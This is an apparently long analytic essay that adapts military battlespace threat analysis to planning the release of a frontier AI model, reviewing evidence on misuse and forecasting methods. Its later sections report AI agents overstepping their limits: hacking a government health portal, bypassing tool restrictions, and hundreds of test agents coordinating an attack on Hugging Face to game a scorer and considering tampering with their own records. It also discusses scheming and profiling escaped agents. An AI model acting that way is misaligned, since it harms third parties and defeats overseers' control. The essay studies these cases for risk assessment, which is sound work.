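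Two years before these tests, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that developers and policymakers were so focused on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that they overlooked the present use of AI for military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. It argued that this focus had also led governments towards limits on computing power and on publishing model parameters, neither of which stops someone from using personal data in a commercial model to find a target.

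The complaint about attention still has merit. Meta's current framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. It counts only outcomes that are net new and either immediate or impossible to remedy, so it might not cover a government that gradually tightens its surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic's tests and cases also support the claim that commercial models can be useful for targeting. Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples, the Gospel and Lavender systems used in Gaza, are weaker evidence for that claim because, as they acknowledge, these systems are not foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots).

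Their remedy is less convincing. They suggest that policymakers may need to remove personal data from the material used to train commercial models and keep military systems separate from those models. But in Anthropic's test of locating people from their posts, the models relied on posts the testers supplied, general knowledge and web searches, not on memorised information about those people. Removing personal data from training might protect some people, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of search.

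The objection also shows a limit of threat profiles. An army that is a developer's lawful customer may still use a model to strike the wrong people. M's team has a template for a criminal gang but none for a customer's mistake, so a map of enemies alone would leave out that harm.

### Biology

A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but the critical steps in making a biological weapon are physical and depend on equipment, materials and practical skill. A high score on a written biology test may therefore overstate how much a model would help a beginner.

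In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented part of a virology project. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

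The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded, a difference that was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

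So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate is more informative, although they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

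The models are also old now. When the trial began in June 2025, participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI models such as o3 and GPT-4.5. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, near the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for frontier models. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it isn't enough to determine what the models of December 2026 would do.

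It also doesn't cover experts, who are harder to judge as threats. Anthropic describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons, and it doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The content of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, so Anthropic recommends offering the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified.

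M's developer has 30 days to decide, so it can't repeat a trial that took eight weeks in the laboratory. The team records significant help with biological weapons as "not ruled out" and recommends limiting advanced biology work to verified institutions. It also notes that suppliers and laboratories are better placed than the developer to notice the physical steps.

### How the domains compare

| Domain | Identifiable actors | Known stages | Measurable outcome | Observable indicators |
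|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Usually, at least by their methods | Yes | Often, as money or data lost | Yes, though security testers look similar |
| Influence operations | Sometimes; clients hide, and some users act lawfully | Yes, but in a loose order | Reach and belief in part; behaviour rarely | Yes, during preparation and on platforms |
| Fraud | Often, once investigators link the accounts | Mostly | Yes, but the figures are incomplete | Across accounts, seldom in one conversation |
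| Surveillance | Often states or their contractors | Partly | Poorly, because victims may not know | While someone is building the system, but rarely afterwards |
| Conventional weapons | Often groups with links to states | Yes, but they differ by weapon | In simulation; field results are rarely public | In software work, but not in manufacturing |
| Biology | Rarely; intent is hard to read | Yes, but the critical ones are physical | Too rare to estimate from past attacks | Some in requests, more at suppliers and laboratories |

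M's team can complete all four steps for fraud and most of them for influence operations. For the other three domains, it can describe the environment and profile some actors, but ranking their courses of action would be mostly guesswork. The team therefore lists those courses unranked and recommends safeguards based on how severe each harm could be and whether the developer could stop it in time.

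When the team combines its maps on day 20, resellers appear on all three. The extortion group and the marketing firm could each use one to return after a ban. In Anthropic's cases, the dating-app studio and some of the biology researchers also reached Claude through resellers. The team had already recommended, based on the cyber map alone, that resellers give each user a separate identifier. Because this would also help against fraud, influence operations and weapons development, the team moves it to the top of its list for the chief executive.

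## How reliable structured threat analysis has proved

By day 20, M's team wants the chief executive to restrict several products, largely because of what it expects criminals to do. The chief executive could reasonably ask how often this kind of analysis is right. Intelligence preparation of the battlespace has rarely been tested directly. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment comparing staffs that use the method with staffs that don't, or a public record of how often enemies chose the course of action a staff had ranked most likely. Most of the evidence comes from training exercises and experiments on related methods.

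### Forecasting what the enemy will do

The closest thing to a field test is a set of about 20 exercises for US division and corps staffs. Fallesen reports in *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (1993) that 75 per cent of the units did not correctly predict the outcome of the close fighting. More than half did not use IPB products to write contingency plans.

These figures are over 30 years old and don't isolate the method's effect, because the outcome of a battle depends on both sides' plans and the exercises had no comparison group. Fallesen also found that staffs often didn't follow the Army's planning procedures, partly because the procedures were imprecise and took longer than the staffs had. The time required is still a practical problem, since M's team is short of time too.

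In one experiment that Fallesen reviews, participants overlooked 78 per cent of the facts that experts considered relevant to a division's plan. Those who overlooked the enemy's second wave of forces and the bridging equipment chose the wrong plan. This supports the basic idea behind IPB, that understanding the situation leads to better decisions, but it doesn't show that following IPB's four steps produces that understanding.

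In another experiment, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which route the enemy would most likely take and how confident they were (*Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, 1989). According to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), pairs of analysts chose among three routes, then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two leading routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

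The new evidence was roughly balanced, so it gave the analysts little reason to become more confident in either route. Yet their confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had picked. They gave more weight to reports that supported their choice, and sometimes dismissed contrary reports as enemy deception. M's analysts could similarly discount evidence that a group was working by hand if they had expected it to automate its attacks.

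CIA's *Limits of Prediction* concludes that analysts do quite well when they extend current trends, but that even the most experienced are reduced to "throwing darts" when they forecast a break from the norm. By that standard, M's team is probably right that extortion groups will use M for routine work, because all eight known groups used the previous model that way. Its forecast for the attack on a shared supplier deserves much less trust, because none of those groups had tried such an attack.

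### Testing the techniques that analysts use

After their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, US intelligence agencies made more use of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer (1999) proposed in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles written for the CIA. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

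For *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use this technique or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man probably belonged to. They had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the man's language, and knew each tribe's share of the population. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the technique chose correctly, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

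The task was difficult partly because the answer depended on the sizes of the tribes. The correct tribe made up 30 per cent of the population and another made up 5 per cent. After all the evidence, their chances were 46 per cent and 8 per cent, nearly the same ratio as before. The evidence therefore fitted both tribes about equally well, and the gap between their chances came almost entirely from their sizes. The technique gives no guidance on such base rates, and three of the 25 analysts using it took them into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked without it.

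M's team could easily make this mistake. A request to look for flaws in an email service could come from a criminal or a security tester. If individual criminals and testers make such requests equally often, and there are 99 testers for every criminal, only 1 per cent of the requests come from criminals.

The technique didn't make the analysts more consistent either. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Only five of the trained analysts followed the central instruction to judge by the evidence against each explanation. The experiment therefore tested the technique as analysts use it after half a day's training, and they might do better if they followed it more closely. The task was also much tidier than real intelligence work, but Dhami and colleagues see no reason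 the technique would help more when the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

Cheikes and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses with 24 employees of a research company, who judged three explanations for a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* using 60 pieces of evidence. The technique reduced the participants' tendency to favour evidence that supported what they already believed, but only among the half who had never worked as intelligence analysts. Because each group was so small, the result justifies little more than trying the technique with newcomers.

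In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) reviewed 63 finished intelligence products and found that 18 made at least some use of a structured technique. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes, though they didn't always explain the reasoning behind the technique. The reviewers knew which products used a structured technique, and they didn't check whether any of the forecasts came true. Analysts may also have chosen structured techniques for subjects that already had several plausible outcomes, which could explain the wider range.

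The earlier studies that Artner and colleagues summarise had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. In two further experiments, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to prepare decision-makers for several futures, not to predict one. This reasonably defends M's list of courses of action, but not the probabilities the team attaches to them.

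### How many threats people miss

Controlled studies of software threat modelling can measure how many threats analysts miss, because experts can work out beforehand which threats a design contains. Several have tested STRIDE, a Microsoft method in which analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system and check each part for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

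In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years as they applied STRIDE to a digital newspaper system. In the first two years, an average team found 21 real threats, reported five false ones and missed 39. Across the three years, teams missed between 64 and 69 per cent of the threats on average. The researchers counted only threats in STRIDE's catalogue, which the students had been taught to use, so these figures exclude any uncatalogued threats the teams missed.

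The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had overlooked. Spending longer on the task didn't reliably help. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to find more of them, perhaps because they understood the task better. One team missed only two threats, but it also reported 15 false ones, the most of any team.

Professionals might miss fewer threats than these students did, but the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received. STRIDE also seemed to help. In the third year, all four teams neglected requirements for verifying users' identities until they applied STRIDE, even though their instructions had told them to cover the subject. They then wrote much more thorough ones. That comparison had no control group, and a second look at the system might have helped without STRIDE.

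Changing the details of the method may not matter much. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared two versions with 45 students. One version examines each part of the diagram separately and the other examines the interactions between parts. Neither accuracy nor the number of threats found per hour differed significantly, but the study couldn't establish that the versions were equivalent.

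The order of work may affect which threats a team finds. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until last. Participants using the first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed the feasibility of attacks in more detail. Those using the second found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. IPB leaves most of its ranking to step 4, so a release team could roughly estimate severity sooner to avoid working mostly on minor threats.

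Mbaka and Tuma describe a study in which 25 practitioners applied centre of gravity analysis, originally a military strategy, to security and produced very accurate results. It was a qualitative case study, so it can't establish whether another method would have worked as well.

### The criticism from Afghanistan

A method can also fail because people use it to study the wrong things. Major General Michael Flynn, the senior US military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, published *Fixing Intel* with Matt Pottinger and Paul Batchelor in January 2010. The paper argued that after eight years of war, US intelligence was only marginally relevant to the overall strategy because it had concentrated on insurgent groups. Analysts knew a lot about the networks that planted roadside bombs, but often couldn't tell a commander who owned the land in a district, who held power there or what the residents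 wanted. The paper recommended that analysts collect information from patrols, aid workers and others who dealt with Afghans, and write about whole districts.

This argument was based on experience, not a controlled study, and was directed more at how analysts spent their time than at any manual. It is still a serious warning about a method whose last two steps are about the threat, because an army that studies only insurgents may keep capturing them without learning why others join.

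Later doctrine addresses part of the criticism. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual warns that military terms can bias the analysis of irregular threats, and it includes tables for evaluating the general population's role in a conflict and for finding information on economic development. However, the four steps have stayed the same, and busy staffs may not fill in the tables.

M's team has a similar imbalance in its knowledge. It knows the extortion group's budget, skills and division of labour, but almost all it knows about hospitals is that they take 60 days to fix a serious flaw. If it learned why fixes take so long, it might find a way to protect hospitals with fewer drawbacks than restricting M.

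### Three errors a reviewer can spot

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a threat actor shares the analyst's values, tends to produce a map on which every criminal behaves sensibly. Another sign of it is that analysts reject a course of action based on what "would make sense" rather than on what criminals have done.

**Anchoring** means staying too close to the first idea or piece of information. Fallesen describes a study in which planners chose their first idea for their own side's plan in every case observed. Even when staffs wrote three plans, these were sometimes known as the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away". Fallesen also found that staffs could do as well or better by developing one option thoroughly, so a single plan may be enough for their own side. But a staff can't choose the enemy's plan, so it has more need of real alternatives when predicting what the enemy will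 do.

A reviewer can look for anchoring by comparing the first draft with the final map. M's team ranked "Faster routine" above "Many networks" on day 14. By day 20 the team knew that M could work alone inside a test network in six of 20 attempts, but it hadn't changed the ranking. There may be a good reason, since the group's money launderer can still handle only four firms a month. The reviewer should ask the team to write down its reason.

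**False completeness** is the belief that a tidy list must be complete. The STRIDE students probably had this belief, and a neat set of templates and matrices could encourage it in M's team. Two signs of it are that nobody has recorded what the team left out and that a newcomer quickly thinks of something missing.

A team can estimate how much it has missed by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two groups list courses of action separately, then compare their lists:

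estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both

Suppose M's analysts list 12 courses of action across their three maps, and a second group that hasn't seen the maps lists 10, with six on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together, the groups have found 16, so about four are missing. The formula assumes that the groups think independently and that every course is equally easy to find. People with similar training tend to think of the same things, so the true total is probably higher.

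### Letting AI write the analysis

A language model could produce a second list in minutes, and armies are interested in using AI for this kind of work. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system for military planning, from IPB to assessing the operation. A language model would interpret the operational plan, other software would combine text, images and other data to describe the battlefield, and wargames would compare the possible courses of action.

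The proposal explains how the parts could fit together but doesn't show that the resulting forecasts would be accurate. Park and colleagues acknowledge that few evaluations of complete systems are public, partly because of military secrecy. They also cite work suggesting that language models can generate courses of action quickly, and reports that the US military already uses Claude to analyse intelligence and help prioritise targets, but neither speed nor adoption shows that forecasts are correct. The large gaps between simulated and human experts in SaferAI's cyber risk study are another reason for caution.

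AI is probably most useful to M's team for finding courses of action the analysts missed, because a person can check a suggested course of action more easily than a suggested probability. The analysts should write their own list first, since otherwise they may anchor on the model's. They should also use a model from another developer, because M's predecessor may share M's blind spots and it would be unwise to let M write the assessment used to decide its own release.

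Before relying on a model, the team could test it by giving it the abuse records from the first half of last year, asking for a list of likely misuse, and counting how many cases from the second half appear on the list. Analysts who hadn't worked on those later cases could take the same test. The model's training data may include accounts of some of the cases, so unpublished ones would make the fairest test.

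### A checklist for a finished threat map

In *Threat modeling* (2020), Yskout, Heyman and colleagues list four questions that threat modelling should answer, ending with "Did we do a good enough job?" Someone outside M's team could try to answer that question in a day with these checks:

| Check | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Omissions | A list of what the team left out and why, and the results of a second group's separate attempt |
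| Evidence about actors | At least one real case behind each important claim about what an actor wants or would avoid |
| Changes of mind | The first ranking, the final ranking and the evidence that changed it, or the reason nothing did |
| Base rates | The number of ordinary users who would trigger each indicator |
| Attention to victims | What the team knows about likely targets, beyond how an attacker would reach them |
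| Use of AI | Which parts a model wrote, and who checked them |
| Forecasts | Dated predictions with probabilities, and the name of the person who will score them |

Only the last check can eventually show whether the team's forecasts are accurate. A simple measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50 per cent will score 0.25.

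M's team makes three forecasts for the first three months after release. Suppose they turn out as follows.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group banned last year returns through a reseller | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| An extortion group tries to use M in several networks at once | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Someone releases a comparable open-weight model | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

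The average is 0.31, which is worse than the team would have scored by forecasting 50 per cent every time. Three forecasts are far too few to judge the team, but the table shows where to look first. The team had assumed that a comparable open-weight model wouldn't appear until at least month 6, so it needs to redo every part of the map that relied on that assumption.

A good safeguard can make a correct warning look wrong. If the developer blocks M from working in several networks, a forecast that criminals will succeed in using it this way may never come true. The team therefore forecasts attempts, which it can often observe even when they fail. It should also record which safeguards it expected to be in place, because some groups won't try if they know M will refuse.

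Scoring forecasts works badly for rare disasters. If no supplier attack happens in the first year, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, but the choice between the two probabilities could decide whether the team should prioritise the supplier attack or beginners' thefts. The team can learn more by forecasting more frequent events that would normally precede the attack, such as attempts by unverified users to find flaws in the same email service.

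## Harm without a hostile user

The first question on the reviewer's checklist is what the team left out. M's team would have to answer that it left out every unintended harm. On day 1 it excluded accidents during testing and internal use, and all three maps it has made since then cover only people who want to misuse M. A customer with an honest task could still do damage, and so could the combined activity of a million such customers.

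People who write about AI risk give unintended harm about as much attention as deliberate harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in August 2024, collects the risks that published frameworks describe and sorts them by cause. Of its first 777 entries, 37 per cent concerned unintentional harm and 35 per cent intentional harm, while most of the others left the intent unclear. The repository has more than doubled since then, so these shares may have changed. They also reflect how often frameworks list a risk rather than how often the harm occurs. Deepfake fraud, for example, can have ten entries if ten frameworks mention it. The figures are a reason to look at both kinds of harm, but M's team can't use them to judge which is more common.

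### How far the Army's exception reaches

The U.S. Army defines a threat by its capability and intent to cause harm, but it also counts harmful conditions as threats, even though a condition such as a flood has no intent. It accepts that steps 1 and 2 may be enough when there is no threat force, as in a natural disaster.

This works for a flood because the terrain determines where the water goes, whatever the relief force does. In step 1 the staff marks out the towns at risk and the days that matter. In step 2 it would skip the usual first task, describing how the threat can affect friendly operations, and start with the terrain. It works out which roads will be under water at each river level, which clinics have generators and where people are likely to gather. A commander can plan a relief operation from these products.

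An AI agent is harder to place in IPB. When it meets an obstacle, it may look for a way round, as an enemy would, even though nobody has told it to do any harm. But it is the developer's own product, and IPB covers the enemy and the surroundings. The Army deals with its own accidents in a separate process called risk management. A release team that stopped after step 2 would therefore have a good description of where M could cause trouble, but no step for working out how.

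The team would also lose its watch list, since indicators and decision points come from step 4. For a flood, the critical values in step 2 can replace much of that list. If a bridge becomes unsafe when the river reaches 4 metres, somebody can watch the gauge. M's team can look for similar values, but only where it knows what to measure.

The Army's exception applies to operations with no enemy. But criminals and honest customers will use M on the same day, perhaps in ways that harm the same hospital, so the team has to decide for each kind of harm whether there is anyone to profile. Harm without a hostile user can come from a model taking unintended actions on a legitimate task, from many agents interacting, or from the gradual effects of ordinary use. IPB applies differently to each.

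### Unintended actions on a legitimate task

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government did not at that stage believe the agent had accessed any personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026).

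Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller cases involving four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It doesn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so its judgement is hard for outsiders to check.

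The largest incident took place in July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a piece of software to exploit, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers hadn't realised that some of the tasks were impossible. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

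The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never put that check in place. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. There was too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. Its counts are therefore estimates, though the broad sequence of events seems well supported.

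Steps 1 and 2 would have been useful here because they can identify risks that don't depend on an enemy. Staff describing the test environment would have listed the package store. By asking what each agent could reach through it, they might have noticed that it connected agents OpenAI wanted to keep apart. They could also have recorded that an impossible task gives an agent more reason to look for another route.

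In step 3, however, the team has no hostile user to analyse. OpenAI launched the agents itself and wanted a valid test result, and whoever set the Medicare task presumably wanted health research. For the same reason, the team can't list a hostile user's courses of action in step 4. It can still use that step's indicators if it ties them to a place instead of a person, for example by checking the package store for anything other than packages.

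For M's team, the main difficulty is scale. Suppose customers give M's coding agent a million tasks a month, and in one task out of 50,000 it breaks into a system it has no permission to use. That would be 20 break-ins a month, twice the number of firms the extortion group hopes to reach. Most would probably do far less damage than extortion, but they would come from customers with clean records, and the abuse team's indicators are designed to find suspicious accounts.

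Testing is also harder. If a long run of tests produces no break-in, the formula the team applied to its failed supplier test gives an upper limit on the break-in rate of about 3 divided by the number of tests. The team would need about 150,000 realistic tasks without a break-in to show with 95 per cent confidence that M breaks in less than once in 50,000 tasks, and it ran 20 attempts in each of its earlier tests. It would do better to limit what the agent can reach by default than to wait for a precise estimate of how often the agent will go too far.

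### Many agents at once

The attack on Hugging Face was also a group effort. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One agent, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Tests of one agent at a time would have revealed very little of this.

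Teams of agents can also do worse than a single agent without attacking anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

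No software could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating even 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

Teams running on Mythos Preview caught fewer cases than the same model working alone, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles and had to balance reaching more readers against spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

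Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves the work to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system or discover that it would harm patients, and those that discovered the harm were less likely to try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A language model classified the behaviours from the agents' transcripts, so the 84 per cent is less certain than the gaps themselves.

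Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. The study covers only Claude models and tasks that force a choice between safety and business goals, so it can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work.

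Those teams had one client, but in many real settings each agent will serve a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had an agent. It covered 77 scenarios across four simulated environments, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the environments, with teams whose agents could message one another.

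| What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of completed research jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing software | Value of completed fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

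In the fourth environment, people ordered food or booked travel as a group, and one of them made a particular request. The single agent fulfilled that request about twice as often as the teams did.

Paliskara and colleagues found that the causes of failure differed between settings. When agents shared a computing budget, larger teams left more of the work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. Making agents read their messages before checkout fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 per cent. At the clinic, better instructions made Opus 5's teams outperform the single agent.

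The comparison somewhat favors the single agent, because it sees every request at once. Strangers with competing interests usually can't share an agent, and may not want to. The studies are still good evidence that a developer can't infer how a group of agents will behave from tests of one.

Step 1 of IPB works well for this kind of harm because M's team can list the budgets, calendars and software projects that several agents will share. In step 2, the team can use the number of agents as a critical value, much as the Army uses wind speed, and repeat the tests when a customer goes from four agents to sixteen. Step 3 again has nothing to analyse, since profiles of the clinic's patients would show only that each of them wants an appointment. Step 4 has no course of action to rank because nobody chose the result, though idle agents and unread messages would be reasonable indicators. M's developer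 would still see only some of the activity, because some of the agents using the same calendar will run on other companies' models.

### Gradual harm from ordinary use

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents overlook a third kind, structural risk. A technology can change the conditions under which everyone makes decisions, and this can cause harm even if no one misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. An analyst who looks for a culprit or a fault will focus on the last step before the harm, which may be the least important.

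Suppose ten employers each use their own method to screen job applications, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is one in ten billion. If they all switch to M, which has the same error rate but makes the same mistake on the same application every time, one good candidate in ten can't get an interview with any of them. No employer has become less accurate, and M has done what each of them asked. Real employers' mistakes already overlap somewhat, so the change would be smaller. But Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each firm used before.

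Some writers expect much larger effects. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that steady improvements in AI could eventually disempower people without any AI system seeking power. As AI takes over more of the work that governments and companies need people to do, people lose some of their influence over those institutions. This forecast covers many years, and it could be wrong about how readily people would give up that influence. An early, small-scale version appears in the paper's interviews with specialists. As agents prove useful, the people overseeing them check less of their work, lose track of what they have done and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

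M's team can describe some of this in steps 1 and 2. The Army's civil considerations already cover organisations and the services people rely on, so the team could record how many employers in one industry use M to screen applicants. But the team's 12-month horizon is too short for a change that takes a decade. There is also no actor for step 3 and no course of action for step 4, and it is hard to set a decision point for a trend with no obvious beginning.

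The idea of uplift doesn't help much with structural harm. If M's developer refused to serve recruiters, the recruiters could use a rival model, so M adds little harm of its own. Every other developer could truthfully make the same argument, and the candidate would still have no interviews. Lawful political advertising presents a similar problem. The team may help most by passing its figures to a regulator or an industry body, which can act on the whole market.

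### Treating the model as the threat actor

Steps 3 and 4 keep failing because there is no adversary. One proposed solution is to treat the AI model itself as the adversary. Bollinger and colleagues did this in June 2026, in a study of how to detect AI systems acting outside human control. They used the Diamond Model, a cybersecurity framework that describes an attack in terms of its adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victim. They believe theirs is the first formal use of such a framework for a non-human adversary.

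Bollinger and colleagues drew up two profiles. The first is of an agent that escapes its developer and accumulates computing power and money. The second is of an agent that an institution has deliberately given access to its systems, such as military logistics, and that gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. The researchers consider the second more urgent because it requires only abilities that current models already have.

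The case for profiling an agent as an adversary is mainly practical. Analysts know how to work from an adversary's actions, even when they can't question it or explain its motives. With a profile, they can ask what the adversary depends on and what signs it would leave. The three specialists interviewed about behaviour agreed that a model's output is the best place to look for those signs. For example, an agent might do far more than a task requires, or apply the skill of a state intelligence agency to a trivial aim. The specialists had little faith in timing as a clue, because an agent could learn to work only during office hours.

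Analysts have some evidence of model behaviour to profile. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 conversations and logs that users shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while avoiding oversight. The monthly number rose nearly fivefold. These counts don't measure how often models scheme, because more people were probably using agents by the end and users tend to share the strangest exchanges.

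When Bollinger and colleagues published their study, they knew of no confirmed real-world incident to test it against. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, and it fits a threat template surprisingly well. The agents had a common objective (a passing score), an organiser, a channel of communication and a fallback when one method failed. Their mistaken belief about the scorer was what the Army would call a peculiarity.

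Calling a model a threat actor is open to objection because the Army's definition requires intent, and nobody knows whether a model has any. Bollinger and colleagues accept this. They use the language of threat actors for convenience and make no claim about what goes on inside a model. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it didn't believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Writing in a profile that the model "wants" to evade its developer would go well beyond that evidence.

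An analyst can describe a model's habits in a threat template without deciding whether they reflect intent, but intent affects what happens after the developer blocks something. If Claude uses link-shortening services out of habit, blocking them should end the problem, but if it is pursuing an aim, it may look for another way to reach the page. The agents in METR's investigation considered replacing the software they were supposed to attack, altering their own records and interfering with the scorer, so they seem to have been pursuing an aim, at least for the length of a task.

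A developer can test this without settling any philosophical question. Bollinger and colleagues borrow a way of describing behaviour from research on AI evaluation:

p(v | π, θ)

This is the probability of a behaviour, v, given the circumstances, π, and the model's hidden properties, θ. Testers can't observe θ, but they can keep the model the same, change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour becomes more common.

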